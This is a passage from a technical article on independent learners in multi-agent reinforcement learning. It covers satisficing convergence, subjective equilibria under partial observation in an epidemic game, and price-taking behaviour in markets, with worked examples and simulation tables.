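Now suppose that he has no such policy. Then Ann stays satisfied whatever Bob does, as long as Bob himself is unsatisfied. Let Bob's policy slide gradually from his current one towards a best response:

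new policy = (1 − λ) × current policy + λ × best response

Bob's shortfall is above ε at λ = 0 and is 0 at λ = 1. It changes continuously, so there is a first value of λ at which it equals ε, and Bob is satisfied there. Ann is satisfied at every earlier point of the slide, and her shortfall is also continuous, so she is satisfied at this point too. Bob can therefore move there in a single step, which puts the two at an ε-equilibrium. The ε-equilibrium of matching pennies at ε = 2/3, in which the mismatcher shows heads a third of the time, arises this way.

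With three or more players, the argument fails because the satisfied players may react differently. Bob's slide might keep Ann satisfied but make Carol dissatisfied.

The argument also needs a continuum of policies, since the exact point where Bob's shortfall reaches ε may lie between two grid points. Yongacoglu and colleagues knew that paths exist among all the policies but not whether any exist on a grid, so they offered no learning algorithm for general two-player games.

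### What the convergence theorem requires

They did prove convergence for symmetric games. For any small probability ψ, if every phase is long enough, the agents are at an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ψ in each phase from some phase onwards. As with regret testing at fixed settings, an unlucky phase can still move the agents away from equilibrium.

Besides symmetry, the theorem requires all agents to run this algorithm, use the same sufficiently fine grid, see the full state, and begin and end their phases together. Every state must be reachable from every other, since otherwise some table entries would stop receiving data. Finally, d must be positive but small enough, in the sense above.

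"Long enough" is a strong condition. Let L be the number of steps that suffice for a satisficing path from any starting point. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that random draws follow such a path, and let u be a lower bound on the probability that all estimates stay accurate over the L or so phases this takes. The proof shows that the long-run probability of being at an ε-equilibrium is at least about

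u·p / (1 − u + u·p)

Misleading estimates therefore have to be rare compared with lucky draws. In the two-state game, two steps suffice, but the proof has each agent draw one particular policy out of 10,201 at each step, which makes p smaller than 1 in 10^16. For this formula to guarantee equilibrium 90% of the time, the probability of a misleading estimate would have to be below about 1 in 10^17. Yongacoglu and colleagues call their value of p a loose bound, and it is, because it counts only one path to one equilibrium. As a result, the theorem can't be used to forecast how long the agents will take to reach equilibrium.

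### Fifty phases of play

The simulation was far more encouraging than the bound. With ε = 2, Yongacoglu and colleagues ran 250 trials of 50 phases, each phase lasting 50,000 steps. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, gives the success rate of two agents who draw a new pair of policies each phase and stop when they hit an ε-equilibrium. Each draw has a 5.6% chance of hitting one.

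| Phase | Trials at an ε-equilibrium | Blind draws at 5.6% per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 43.8% |
| 50 | 91.2% | 94.4% |

A 1% grid allows about 104 million pairs of policies, and the agents in one trial visited at most 50 of them. They could succeed because ε-equilibria were common, making up roughly one pair in eighteen if the initial policies were random. A tolerance of 2 is generous because, at a discount factor of 0.8, an agent can lose 0.4 at every step and still count as satisfied.

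The comparison is rough because 5.6% of 250 is only 14 trials, but the learners did about as well as random guessing would with perfect knowledge of when to stop. Unsatisfied agents combined random draws with gradient-type steps, but there is little sign that those steps sped up the search. The algorithm's main strength seems to be its stopping rule. Each agent used its own rewards to decide whether to stay, and the two usually stayed at the right moment.

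A stricter tolerance would make the search much longer. Each pair has four probabilities, one for each player in each state, so once ε is small, halving it typically cuts the share of acceptable pairs to about a sixteenth. If that scaling already held at ε = 2, then about one pair in 290 would qualify at ε = 1. The search would then take about 14 million steps, or more if phases of 50,000 steps were too short to detect the smaller shortfalls.

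A coarser grid shrinks the search. At a spacing of 10%, each agent has at most 121 policies, so there are fewer than 15,000 pairs. The coarsest grid that still contains an ε-equilibrium would be best, but finding it requires knowing the game. Adding states enlarges the search. With ten states and two actions, a 1% grid holds about 10^20 policies per agent.

A fast method that works for all games is unlikely to exist. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that computing even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard in stochastic games. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium, so finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is at least as hard.

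Yongacoglu and colleagues see no conflict between the hardness result and their own results, because their algorithm is randomised and they make no claim about its speed. The second reason seems more important, since agents can be certain to converge eventually and still take longer than any real deployment would last. The hardness result covers stochastic games in general, so it does not by itself rule out fast learning in symmetric ones.

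### Agents that update at different times

Assuming that all agents' phases begin and end together is reasonable where time has natural breaks, such as a sports league's off-season, but less so for agents built separately. If one agent changes policy partway through another's phase, the second agent's tables mix data from two environments, and its estimates may not describe the current one.

In *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) removed the shared schedule for a different algorithm and class of games. Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, anywhere between T and R·T steps for a fixed ratio R. It follows a deterministic policy but takes a random action in a small share of steps. At the end of a phase, an agent whose policy looks clearly worse than the best one switches to an estimated best response or, with some probability, keeps its current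 policy.

Two features matter most, and the first is a constant learning rate. The earlier algorithms average all the data in a phase, so an agent with 10,000 observations from before a partner's change needs another 10,000 before the old data falls to half the weight. With a constant rate of 0.08, each new observation multiplies the old data's weight by 0.92, so about 0.02% is left after 100 observations of the same entry. The drawback is that the estimates never stop fluctuating, so the rate still has to be small.

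The other feature is inertia, which means that a dissatisfied agent sometimes keeps its current policy. The proof groups the agents' update times into bursts. Within a burst, each agent gets at most R + 1 chances to change policy. After the burst, no agent updates for at least T/N steps, where N is the number of agents, so everyone's estimates have time to recover. With some fixed positive probability, a single agent then switches to a best response during the next burst while all the others keep their policies through inertia. A series of such bursts moves the group along a path in which agents switch to best responses one at a time.

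The agents' policies form an exact equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the learning rates are small enough and the phases long enough. This holds in weakly acyclic stochastic games, where best responses by one agent at a time can always lead to an equilibrium without randomisation. The class includes teams with identical rewards but excludes rock-paper-scissors, which has no such equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, however, and the 2021 theorem covers it.

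The simulation used another game with two players, two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.8. One state is good and the other is poor, and in both an agent earns more immediately by matching its partner's action. From the poor state, though, the players reach the good one with probability 0.9 if they mismatch and only 0.25 if they match. In equilibrium, they match in the good state and mismatch in the poor one. Each phase lasted a random number of steps between 5,000 and 15,000.

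Over 500 trials, the share of agent pairs at equilibrium rose from 26.4% at the start to 62.0% after 10,000 steps, 97.4% after 30,000 and 98.4% after 40,000. Nearly all pairs reached equilibrium in fewer steps than one phase of the 2021 simulation. They had far less to search because, without randomisation, each agent has only four policies. Of the 16 possible policy pairs, 4 are equilibria, which is why about a quarter of the trials started at one.

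Yongacoglu and colleagues state that the same repair works for satisficing agents in symmetric games, "with appropriate modifications", but they do not prove it. The argument would probably transfer, since it depends mainly on quiet stretches and inertia and less on how agents choose new policies. Even then, two forms of coordination would remain, because all agents would run the same algorithm and R would limit how much faster one agent may update than another. An agent that revised its policy every few steps could keep all the others from learning anything reliable.

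### Which equilibrium the learners reach

The algorithms so far replace a policy in one step. Practical systems usually update policies gradually, partly for stability. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) found that gradual updates change which equilibrium independent learners reach, even when the set of equilibria stays the same.

Their agents keep two Q-tables. One determines how the agent acts and stays fixed during a phase, while the other learns. At the end of the phase the agent usually moves the acting table part of the way towards the learned one:

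acting Q ← (1 − α) × acting Q + α × learned Q

At α = 1 this is the earlier algorithm's abrupt replacement. Agents also keep exploring at a fixed rate, and they learn by Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that accounts for the agent's own future exploration when it values an action. Martucci and colleagues proved that these agents converge in weakly acyclic games for any exploration rate between 0 and 1, given long enough phases, whereas the 2017 algorithm required a small rate. The equilibria and weak acyclicity here are defined for policies that include the exploration. Phases are again synchronised.

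They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to see which equilibrium the agents reach. Each agent remembers only whether both players cooperated in the previous round, which gives two states and four policies per agent. Two equilibria can coexist. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both play a short-memory version of grim trigger, cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting otherwise. Suppose each agent gets 0.8 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. With 10% exploration, both are equilibria under their formula whenever the discount factor is above about 0.48.

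With abrupt updates and random starting policies, the agents reach the cooperative equilibrium a quarter of the time. The agent that updates first adopts a best response to the other's policy, and only one of the four possible policies, grim trigger, leads to cooperation. With gradual updates, the fraction can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and the exploration rate.

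The mechanism is clearest when one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each agent's best response is the policy the other is using now, so the first to switch decides the outcome. With abrupt updates, each is equally likely to be first. With very small steps, the agent with more to gain from switching tends to get there sooner, because its acting values move faster. Let x be the defector's gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player after a round of mutual cooperation, and y the grim-trigger player's gain from defecting against a constant defector in the same state. If the starting values are uniformly random, the probability of ending in cooperation is

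x / (2y) if x ≤ y, and 1 − y / (2x) if x > y

If we ignore exploration, the payoffs above make y always 0.5, the payoff a player loses when exploited for one round. At a discount factor of 0.95, the defector compares 0.8 forever, worth 16, with 1 once and then 0.5 forever, worth 10.5. So x is 5.5, and the pair ends in cooperation about 95% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.5, x is only 0.1 and the probability of cooperation falls to 10%. With abrupt updates, the probability would be 50% in both cases.

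These formulas apply in the limit of tiny steps and exact estimates. The simulations also used exact values instead of learned ones, and the formula predicted their results well for α up to about a half. It is an open question how far the effect extends beyond this game. But the game does show that a convergence proof can hold for every step size even though the step size largely determines what the agents end up earning.

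In the satisficing algorithm, the tolerance and the grid have a comparable influence. If the draws are purely random, the search is most likely to stop at an equilibrium with many acceptable policy pairs around it, whether or not its payoffs are high.

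## An epidemic game with twenty players: settling on what looks best locally

The convergence results for stochastic games in the previous section assume that every agent sees the full state, which is rarely realistic in a large group. A driver knows where her own car is, and perhaps that a certain road is congested, but not the position of every other car. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies independent learners with such a partial view. These learners can also converge, but possibly only to a subjective equilibrium.

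The setting is a mean-field game, a model of many similar agents who affect each other only through the make-up of the group. Each agent has a local state, such as its health. Its reward and next local state depend on its current local state, its action and the mean field, which is the share of agents in each local state. An agent is therefore affected by how many others are ill, but not by which ones. Classical mean-field theory assumes infinitely many agents. Here the number is finite, so a single agent's behaviour can shift the shares.

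### Four ways to see the group

The global state is the list of every agent's local state, and an observation channel determines what each agent sees of it. Yongacoglu and colleagues compare four channels. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the number of different observations an agent could make in a game with 20 agents, each in good, medium or bad health.

| Channel | What the agent sees | Possible observations |
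|---|---|---|
| Global | Every agent's local state | About 3.5 billion |
| Mean-field | Its own local state and the exact share of agents in each state | 630 |
| Compressed | Its own local state and a coarse signal about the shares | 6 |
| Local | Its own local state | 3 |

A navigation system that grades road congestion as low, moderate or high provides compressed observations. Agents may also discard information on purpose, because a small Q-table fills up much faster.

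### Why the past matters

Even if the other agents keep stationary policies, an agent's current observation may leave out something that its past observations would reveal.

One example in the work has three agents, here called Ann, Bob and Carol. They all start in a lobby, and at each step anyone there may move to room 1 or room 2, with equal probability. Once in a room, Ann stays there, while Bob always heads for room 2. Carol is penalized whenever at least half the group is in the same place as she is. She sees how many people are in each place, but not who they are.

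Suppose Carol is in the lobby and sees one person in each room. If everyone was in the lobby a moment ago, there is a 50% chance that Bob is in room 1 and about to move. But if she saw the same thing a moment ago, Bob has already had his chance to move, so he must be in room 2 and neither of them will move now. Carol's current observation is the same in both cases, so she can distinguish them only by remembering what she saw before.

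If Ann and Bob followed the same policy, it wouldn't matter which of them was in which room. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under mean-field observation, if all the other agents use the same stationary policy, an agent that knows its current observation gains nothing from also considering the past. But independent learners choose their policies separately, so they will rarely all use the same one.

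When agents have less information, those without memory may have no objective equilibrium to find, even if they all use the same policy. In a second example, each agent sees only its own level, from 1 to 10. At each step, the level moves to the group's average, rounded up, or occasionally jumps to 10. Agents earn more the better they guess how the group is distributed. An agent that has just jumped to 10 learns nothing about the group from its current level, although its previous level would have shown roughly where the average was. In an earlier draft, Yongacoglu and colleagues note that no set of memoryless policies in this game is an exact equilibrium from every starting point.

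### What Q-learning converges to

An agent can still run Q-learning by using its observation in place of the state. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this the most naive strategy and warns that Q-learning may oscillate with it. But if all policies stay fixed, the estimates converge. According to *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021), work from 1994 proved this for a single agent but did not establish what the limits meant. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) showed that the limits are the correct values for a different, simpler environment.

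Yongacoglu and colleagues extend this result to games. It holds for all four channels if every policy gives each action a positive probability and the long-run frequencies of the global states don't depend on the starting state.

The simpler environment comes from averaging over what the agent cannot see. Let B(x | y) be the long-run share of the time that the global state is x, counting only the steps at which the agent observes y. The averaged rewards and transition probabilities are

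r̂(y, a) = Σ_x B(x | y) r(x, a)

P̂(y′ | y, a) = Σ_x B(x | y) P(y′ | x, a)

where r(x, a) is the agent's expected reward in global state x, and P(y′ | x, a) is the probability that it observes y′ next. The agent's Q-table converges to W, the value of each action in the averaged environment if the agent acts optimally there from then on:

W(y, a) = r̂(y, a) + γ Σ_y′ P̂(y′ | y, a) max_a′ W(y′, a′)

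Its table of state values converges to V, the value of its current policy π in the same environment:

V(y) = Σ_a π(a | y) ( r̂(y, a) + γ Σ_y′ P̂(y′ | y, a) V(y′) )

The frequencies B depend on everyone's policy, including the agent's own, so an agent that behaves differently will also learn different values for its actions. In an ordinary single-agent problem, Q-learning reaches the same values whichever policy the agent explores with.

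In a made-up example, a fisher cannot see the fish stock. A day's fishing depletes the fishing ground for the next day, and a day ashore lets it recover. Fishing earns 1 on a recovered ground and 0 on a depleted one, while a day ashore earns 0.3 from other work. The discount factor is 0.8.

Suppose the fisher fishes on a random 10% of days. The ground is then recovered 90% of the time, so fishing earns 0.9 on average. A Q-learner without memory values fishing at 4.5, which is what 0.9 a day forever would be worth, and a day ashore at 3.9. If the fisher acted on these values and fished every day, the first day would earn 0.9 on average and later days nothing. Even the best plan, fishing every other day, is worth only 3.4 starting from a recovered ground.

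A fisher who goes out on 90% of days reaches the opposite conclusion. The ground is recovered only 10% of the time, so fishing is worth 1.3 and a day ashore is worth 1.5. A fisher who keeps switching to whichever option currently looks better will alternate between the two habits forever. The estimates can therefore converge under every fixed policy while a learner that acts on them oscillates.

Values of this kind can still be useful in practice. Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a 2019 ride-sharing study by Li and colleagues, in which each driver learned values for actions given local observations. These were not strictly Q-values, but the method outperformed earlier centralised ones.

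### Satisfied with half the reward

An agent can run the satisficing test on V and W, since it can estimate both from its own experience. Its policy is a subjective ε-best response if

V(y) ≥ max_a W(y, a) − ε, for every observation y

A subjective Q-equilibrium, or subjective ε-equilibrium, is a set of policies that all pass this test. The test uses the same inequality as in the two-state game, where agents saw the full state and both sides therefore converged to true values. When agents see only part of the state, both sides are values for the averaged environment, so passing the test may be weak evidence of how well an agent could really do.

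A variant of the earlier example with an alternating partner shows how large the gap can be. The partner now switches between heads and tails, following a hidden state that flips at every step. An agent earns 1 when it matches the partner and 0 otherwise. It sees nothing before it chooses, has no memory, and has a discount factor of 0.8.

The partner plays heads half the time, so each action earns 0.5 on average. The value of either action satisfies W = 0.5 + 0.8W, so W = 2.5. Every memoryless policy is also worth V = 2.5. The agent therefore passes the test even at ε = 0, whichever policy it follows. If the partner earns the same reward regardless of what happens, it is satisfied too, and the pair is at a subjective equilibrium.

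An agent that remembered its last action and payoff could do much better. After a match, the partner is about to switch actions, so the agent should switch too. After a mismatch, the partner is about to switch to the agent's current action, so the agent should stay, which makes this strategy the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift. The first guess earns 0.5 on average and every later step earns 1, for a total of 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5. By the objective standard, the satisfied agent falls short by 2.

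The agent's own record contains the evidence it needs, because each action and payoff together predict the next payoff perfectly. Kalai and Lehrer's older definition of subjective equilibrium requires beliefs to be consistent with the observed course of play, so an agent who believed that each match was a coin toss would fail it. Subjective Q-equilibrium is weaker because it only requires the agent to have the right averages for each observation.

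An agent can close the gap by remembering recent observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel proved that Q-learning also converges when the agent uses a window of this history. They bound the loss from a short window under a condition called filter stability, which roughly means that recent data eventually outweigh whatever the agent first assumed about the hidden state. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) applies the same approach to problems with continuous observations.

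But memory makes the table grow quickly. With 6 possible observations and 3 actions, an agent that remembers one previous step has 108 situations to learn about, and one that remembers two has 1,944. Games add a further difficulty, because if the other agents also use memory, what they remember becomes part of the hidden state.

### Where an equilibrium is known to exist

Under global observation, subjective and objective equilibrium are essentially the same, and both exist. Under mean-field observation, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a subjective ε-equilibrium exists for every ε above 0. They show that the game has an exact objective equilibrium in which all agents use the same policy, then adjust that policy slightly so that every action has positive probability. Because the agents still share one policy, their estimates converge to the true values, and the adjustment makes each of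 them worse off by less than ε. This equilibrium is therefore also an objective ε-equilibrium.

Whether a subjective equilibrium exists under compressed or local observation is an open problem. The convergence results for these two channels assume that one does. Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest that an approximation for large populations could be used to prove existence in some cases.

The fisher example shows that a satisfactory policy may not exist. Suppose the only available policies are to fish on 10% or on 90% of days. The first falls short of what looks best by 2.7 and the second by 0.9, so the fisher is never satisfied if ε is below 0.9. If the fisher can choose any percentage, fishing on 70% of days is satisfactory. Fishing and staying ashore then both seem to earn 0.3 a day, although fishing every other day would earn 0.65.

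The learning algorithm has the same structure as the one for the two-state game, but uses observations in place of states. The convergence proof also reuses the argument about a growing group of imitators. That argument still holds under mean-field observation because swapping two agents with the same policy doesn't change the long-run frequencies of the global states, so the two agents' estimates have the same limits.

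The resulting theorem covers mean-field observation. Its conditions on the algorithm, the shared grid, the error allowance and the phases are like those for the two-state game. Its conclusion is also similar, except that the group reaches a subjective ε-equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't determine which subjective equilibrium the agents reach. The existence proof produces one at which the agents' estimates are true, but the algorithm doesn't guide the agents towards it. They draw their policies separately and stop as soon as everyone is satisfied, so they may well stop at a subjective equilibrium that is not an objective one.

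### Twenty agents in an epidemic

The simulation used compressed observation, one of the two channels for which the existence of an equilibrium is unproven. Each of the 20 agents is in good, medium or bad condition. It sees its own condition and a signal, which is "high" if at least 7 of the 20 agents (35%) are in bad condition and "low" otherwise. Each step in bad condition carries a penalty of 10, on top of the reward or penalty for the chosen action. The discount factor is 0.8.

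| Action | Reward | Effect on the agent's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | 5 | Good or medium may worsen, and bad stays bad |
| Wait | 0 | No change |
| Seek care | −3 | Medium becomes good with probability 75%; bad becomes medium with probability 50% and good with probability 25% |

The agents affect each other only through the risk of going out. If b is the share of agents in bad condition, an agent in medium condition who goes out falls to bad with probability

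0.15 + 0.85 / (1 + e^(−12(b − 0.3)))

This is 35% when four agents are in bad condition, 57.5% when there are six and 93% when there are ten.

The signal is "low" whether four, five or six agents are in bad condition, but the best choice can differ between these cases. If the number stayed constant, the best choice for an agent in medium condition, given the game's payoffs, would be to go out if it were four, to seek care if it were five and to wait if it were six.

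Yongacoglu and colleagues designed the game to encourage what they call a sensible policy. An agent in good condition goes out, and one in bad condition seeks care. An agent in medium condition goes out if the signal is low and waits if it is high. (In the earlier draft, Yongacoglu and colleagues printed this policy with waiting and seeking care swapped. The final version corrects it.)

The experiment consisted of 250 trials of 20 phases, numbered 0 to 19, with 25,000 steps in each phase. The tolerance ε was 5 and the error allowance was 1.5. A trial counted as being at a subjective equilibrium if all 20 agents judged themselves to be ε-best-responding.

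| Phase | Trials at a subjective equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 74.0% |
| 15 | 81.6% |
| 19 | 84.4% |

The average number of satisfied agents rose quickly to 19.75 out of 20 and stayed there. Together, these figures imply that in the trials that were not at equilibrium at the end, typically only one or two agents were unsatisfied. Requiring all 20 agents to be satisfied at once is demanding. If each were satisfied 98.75% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would be satisfied at once only 78% of the time.

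Far fewer agents used the sensible policy than were satisfied. Yongacoglu and colleagues conclude that play often settled with different agents using different policies. That seems right, but the low count is weak evidence about how good the sensible policy was. The grid contained roughly 2 × 10^22 policies, and the count included only agents whose policy matched the sensible one exactly. An agent choosing uniformly at random from the grid would almost never pick it, however good it was.

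### How much a tolerance of 5 allows

The speed of the search suggests that satisfactory policies were easy to find. In the algorithm as printed, an unsatisfied agent draws a new policy with probability 0.25 after each phase and otherwise keeps its old one. After five phases, an agent therefore has at least a 24% chance of still having its starting policy, and on average almost five of the 20 agents will. Yet in more than half of the trials, all 20 were satisfied by then. An agent that stayed unsatisfied for a whole trial would draw only about five new policies.

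So either a large share of policies passed the test, at least once the other agents had adjusted, or the simulation used a more efficient search rule than the printed one. The second is possible because the convergence theorem also allows faster update rules, such as switching to a best response.

The test was lenient relative to the payoffs. At a discount factor of 0.8, a tolerance of 5 allows an agent to lose 1 at every step. Going out earns 5, so this is equivalent to giving up one outing in five forever. With the error allowance, the agents kept any policy whose estimated shortfall was at most 6.5.

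The next table gives the values of three policies, calculated from the game's payoffs assuming that four agents are always in bad condition. Under all three policies, an agent goes out in good condition and seeks care in bad condition. The policies differ only in what the agent does in medium condition.

| Choice in medium condition | Value from good | Value from medium | Value from bad | Largest shortfall |
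|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go out | 8.4 | 3.2 | −12.6 | 0 |
| Seek care | 7.9 | 2.1 | −13.2 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 6.8 | 0 | −14.5 | 3.2 |

All three pass easily, so a satisfied agent could be doing almost anything in medium condition. But the test rules out serious mistakes. An agent that always goes out when in bad condition never recovers and gets −5 at every step, for a value of −25, which is 12.4 below the best policy. Always waiting in good condition has a value of 0, which is 8.4 below the best policy.

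This limits what the simulation can show about learning in a group. For an agent in good or bad condition, the best action is the same however many others are in bad condition, as long as that number stays constant. The best action depends on the others only in medium condition, where the tolerance often accepts every choice. If ten agents were always in bad condition, though, going out in medium condition would fail the test. Still, agents could pass most of the test by learning what to do in good and bad condition, without adapting to each other very much.

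The wide tolerance also helps explain why the satisfied agents had such varied policies. A population in which some agents wait in medium condition, others seek care and the rest go out can be a subjective equilibrium at ε = 5 even if many could do better by switching. Yongacoglu and colleagues report how often the agents were satisfied but not what they earned, so the results don't show how much the agents lost by settling.

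A tolerance of 0.5 would separate the three policies in the table, but the agents would then need much more accurate estimates to tell whether they had passed. They might also search forever, since the existence proof doesn't cover compressed observation and the game may have no subjective equilibrium at that tolerance.

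## A market of price-takers: when ignoring the others does little harm

An agent can be satisfied according to its own model and still earn far less than it could, like the agent in the previous section that thought its alternating partner was choosing at random. In a large market, a wrong model may barely reduce what an agent earns. A wheat farmer usually treats the price of wheat as something she can't affect, like the weather, although every sack she sells lowers it slightly. Economists call this price-taking.

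Arslan and Yüksel (2020), in *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty for Dynamic Games*, extend the idea to games played over many steps. Each agent has a local state, such as a stock of goods, and the agents affect each other only through a shared variable y, such as a price. In simplified notation,

next x_i = f_i(x_i, u_i, y, noise)

y = g(h, x, u, noise)

Here x_i and u_i are agent i's state and action, x and u list all agents' states and actions, and h is a hidden state of the environment, which the agents' behaviour can also change. An agent's reward depends on its own state, its own action and y. It remembers its own history and all past values of y, but must act before seeing the current value. It doesn't know the function g, or even that other agents exist. It believes y comes from an outside random process that its actions cannot affect.

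### What the belief has to match

Agent i's belief is a probability distribution ζ_i over whole sequences of y. A set of policies is a subjective equilibrium under beliefs of exogenous uncertainty if there are beliefs that meet two conditions.

1. Each agent's policy earns the highest expected discounted reward that is possible if y follows ζ_i whatever the agent does.

2. Each ζ_i equals the true distribution of y that the agents' policies jointly produce.

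The second condition requires the agent's belief to include every trend, cycle and correlation in the price, so the agent could not mistake an alternating price for a series of coin tosses. But the condition covers only y, not how y varies with the agent's own actions. An agent that studied only the price history would find nothing wrong with its belief, and would have to experiment to discover its influence on the price.

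Arslan and Yüksel illustrate this with electricity. Each of N consumers uses 0, 1 or 2 units, and the price per unit equals average consumption. A consumer who uses u units at price y gets a net benefit of u − uy. If consumers expected a price below 1, all of them would use 2 units and the price would be 2. If they expected a price above 1, nobody would use any and the price would be 0. At a price of 1, every level of use gives a net benefit of 0, so price-takers are willing to choose any level. If consumers don't randomise, the equilibria are therefore exactly the cases in which average consumption is 1.

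A consumer who uses 2 units at such an equilibrium could gain 1/N by dropping to 1 unit, which would lower the price to 1 − 1/N. Nobody else could gain by switching, so with 1,000 consumers the most anyone loses by not switching is 0.001.

Arslan and Yüksel proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists in every game with finitely many states, actions and values of y, provided that agents discount the future and may randomise over complete plans. The result also covers many continuous games. They start from any joint policy, work out the distribution of y it produces, and find each agent's best policies against that distribution. A joint policy that is among the best responses to its own distribution is an equilibrium, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The agents here remember everything they have seen, unlike the memoryless agents in the epidemic game, for which existence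 was an open problem.

These equilibria can also be easier to compute than objective ones. Arslan and Yüksel (2024) point out in *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty* that an agent at a Nash equilibrium may have to estimate the others' hidden states, their estimates of each other's states, and so on without end. A price-taker only has to forecast y. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Arslan and Yüksel give conditions under which the equilibrium policies have an explicit form.

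### One seller among n

A small market shows how the cost of price-taking depends on the number of sellers. Suppose n sellers choose outputs at the same time, and the price is 20 minus their average output. One more unit from a single seller lowers the price by 1/n. Producing q units costs q²/2, so a seller's profit is

price × q − q²/2

A price-taker maximises its expected profit by setting its output q equal to the expected price. If all sellers do this, the price p satisfies p = 20 − p, so the price and each seller's output are both 10, and each seller earns 50.

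Now suppose that one seller learns that its output affects the price, while the others keep producing 10. Its profit is q(10 + 10/n − q/n) − q²/2, which is highest at q = 10(n + 1)/(n + 2). The improvement over price-taking is

50 / (n(n + 2))

| Sellers | Best output for the informed seller | Its profit | Loss from price-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 66.67 | 16.67 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
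| 10 | 9.17 | 50.42 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 50.005 | 0.005 |

The loss falls roughly as 1/n². A price-taker produces 10/(n + 2) too much, and because profit is nearly flat around its maximum, halving this error cuts the loss to about a quarter. In the electricity example, the loss falls only as 1/N, because indifferent consumers may be a whole unit away from their best choice however many there are.

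The table measures what one seller gives up when the others don't change. If all sellers cut their output to 6.67, each would earn 66.67 for any n, but a single seller in a large market cannot bring that about. In markets with few sellers, however, price-taking is both costly and easier to detect.

### When the equilibrium is nearly objective

Arslan and Yüksel generalise the example. For every ε above 0, there is a population size beyond which every subjective equilibrium of this kind is also an objective ε-equilibrium. The theorem allows agents to have different rewards and dynamics, but it requires several other conditions.

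- The shared variable depends on the agents only through aggregates, such as the average action.
- One agent's effect on these aggregates vanishes as the population grows.
- Rewards, dynamics and the shared variable respond continuously.
- The random events that affect one agent's local state are independent of those that affect the others.

The proof compares the effect of an agent's new policy under two models. In the agent's own model, the change does not affect y. In the true model it does, but in a large population the effect is so small that the agent's history has almost the same distribution under both models. Each policy therefore performs almost the same under both, and a policy that is optimal in the agent's model is nearly optimal in the true one. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the gap can disappear, making the subjective equilibrium a Nash equilibrium.

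The theorem gives no general rate, so a designer can't use it to determine whether 50 agents are enough. The continuity requirement also excludes some realistic cases. Suppose an electricity grid fails whenever average demand exceeds a limit. If demand is exactly at the limit, one consumer among a million can cause a blackout, and treating the grid's condition as outside noise is then a serious mistake. The signal in the epidemic game has a similar threshold, since a single agent falling ill can switch it from low to high.

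### Other standards for a wrong belief

Several other equilibrium concepts also let agents optimise against a wrong model. They differ in what the model must get right.

*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) studies stationary equilibria, in which each agent assumes that the distribution of the others' states stays constant at its long-run average. Arslan and Yüksel observe that with finitely many agents, anyone who watches the population can see this distribution fluctuate.

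Dudebout and Shamma introduced empirical-evidence equilibrium in *Empirical evidence equilibria in stochastic games* (2012). Each agent sees a signal s from the environment, keeps a limited memory z, and has a local state x. Its model μ must satisfy

μ(s | z, x) = the long-run frequency of s among the steps at which the agent's memory is z and its state is x

How much the agent must get right depends on its memory. The condition resembles the one for subjective Q-equilibrium, except that here the agent's model of the signal leaves out its current action.

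When there are only a few agents, ignoring their influence on each other can do much more harm than in a large market, where each agent barely moves the price. Dudebout and Shamma (2014), in *Exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria in perfect-monitoring repeated games yield correlated equilibria*, consider repeated games in which everyone sees all past actions. If the agents' models treat the opponents' behaviour as external, play forms a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, but no player can gain in the current round by deviating from its assigned action. The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Two agents who ignore their influence on each other therefore cannot sustain cooperation, because their models leave out the possibility that defecting now could be punished later.

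In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that feedback from equilibrium play cannot contradict, so beliefs about untried actions can be badly wrong. Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine did so independently in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium has the same weakness, and Arslan and Yüksel show its effect in the electricity example. All the consumers may leave their power off, each believing that using any would push the price to 1 or more. The price is then 0, and nothing contradicts the belief because nobody tests it. With ten consumers, one who used 2 units would in fact pay 0.2 for each and gain 1.6. With 1,000 consumers the gain would be almost 2, so a larger population makes this mistake slightly worse.

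In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, each agent has a fixed set of models that may not include the true one. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (Hamed, Marden and Shamma, 2026) summarises the agent's equilibrium belief as the model in its set that best fits the outcomes it observes. Suppose that 100 sellers in the market above all believe that one extra unit of their own output lowers the price by 0.5, when the true figure is 0.01. Each estimates only the general level of the price. They settle at an output of 8 and a price of 12, which their model fits perfectly as long as nobody varies output. A seller who knew the true figure would produce 11.84 and earn 7.5 more.

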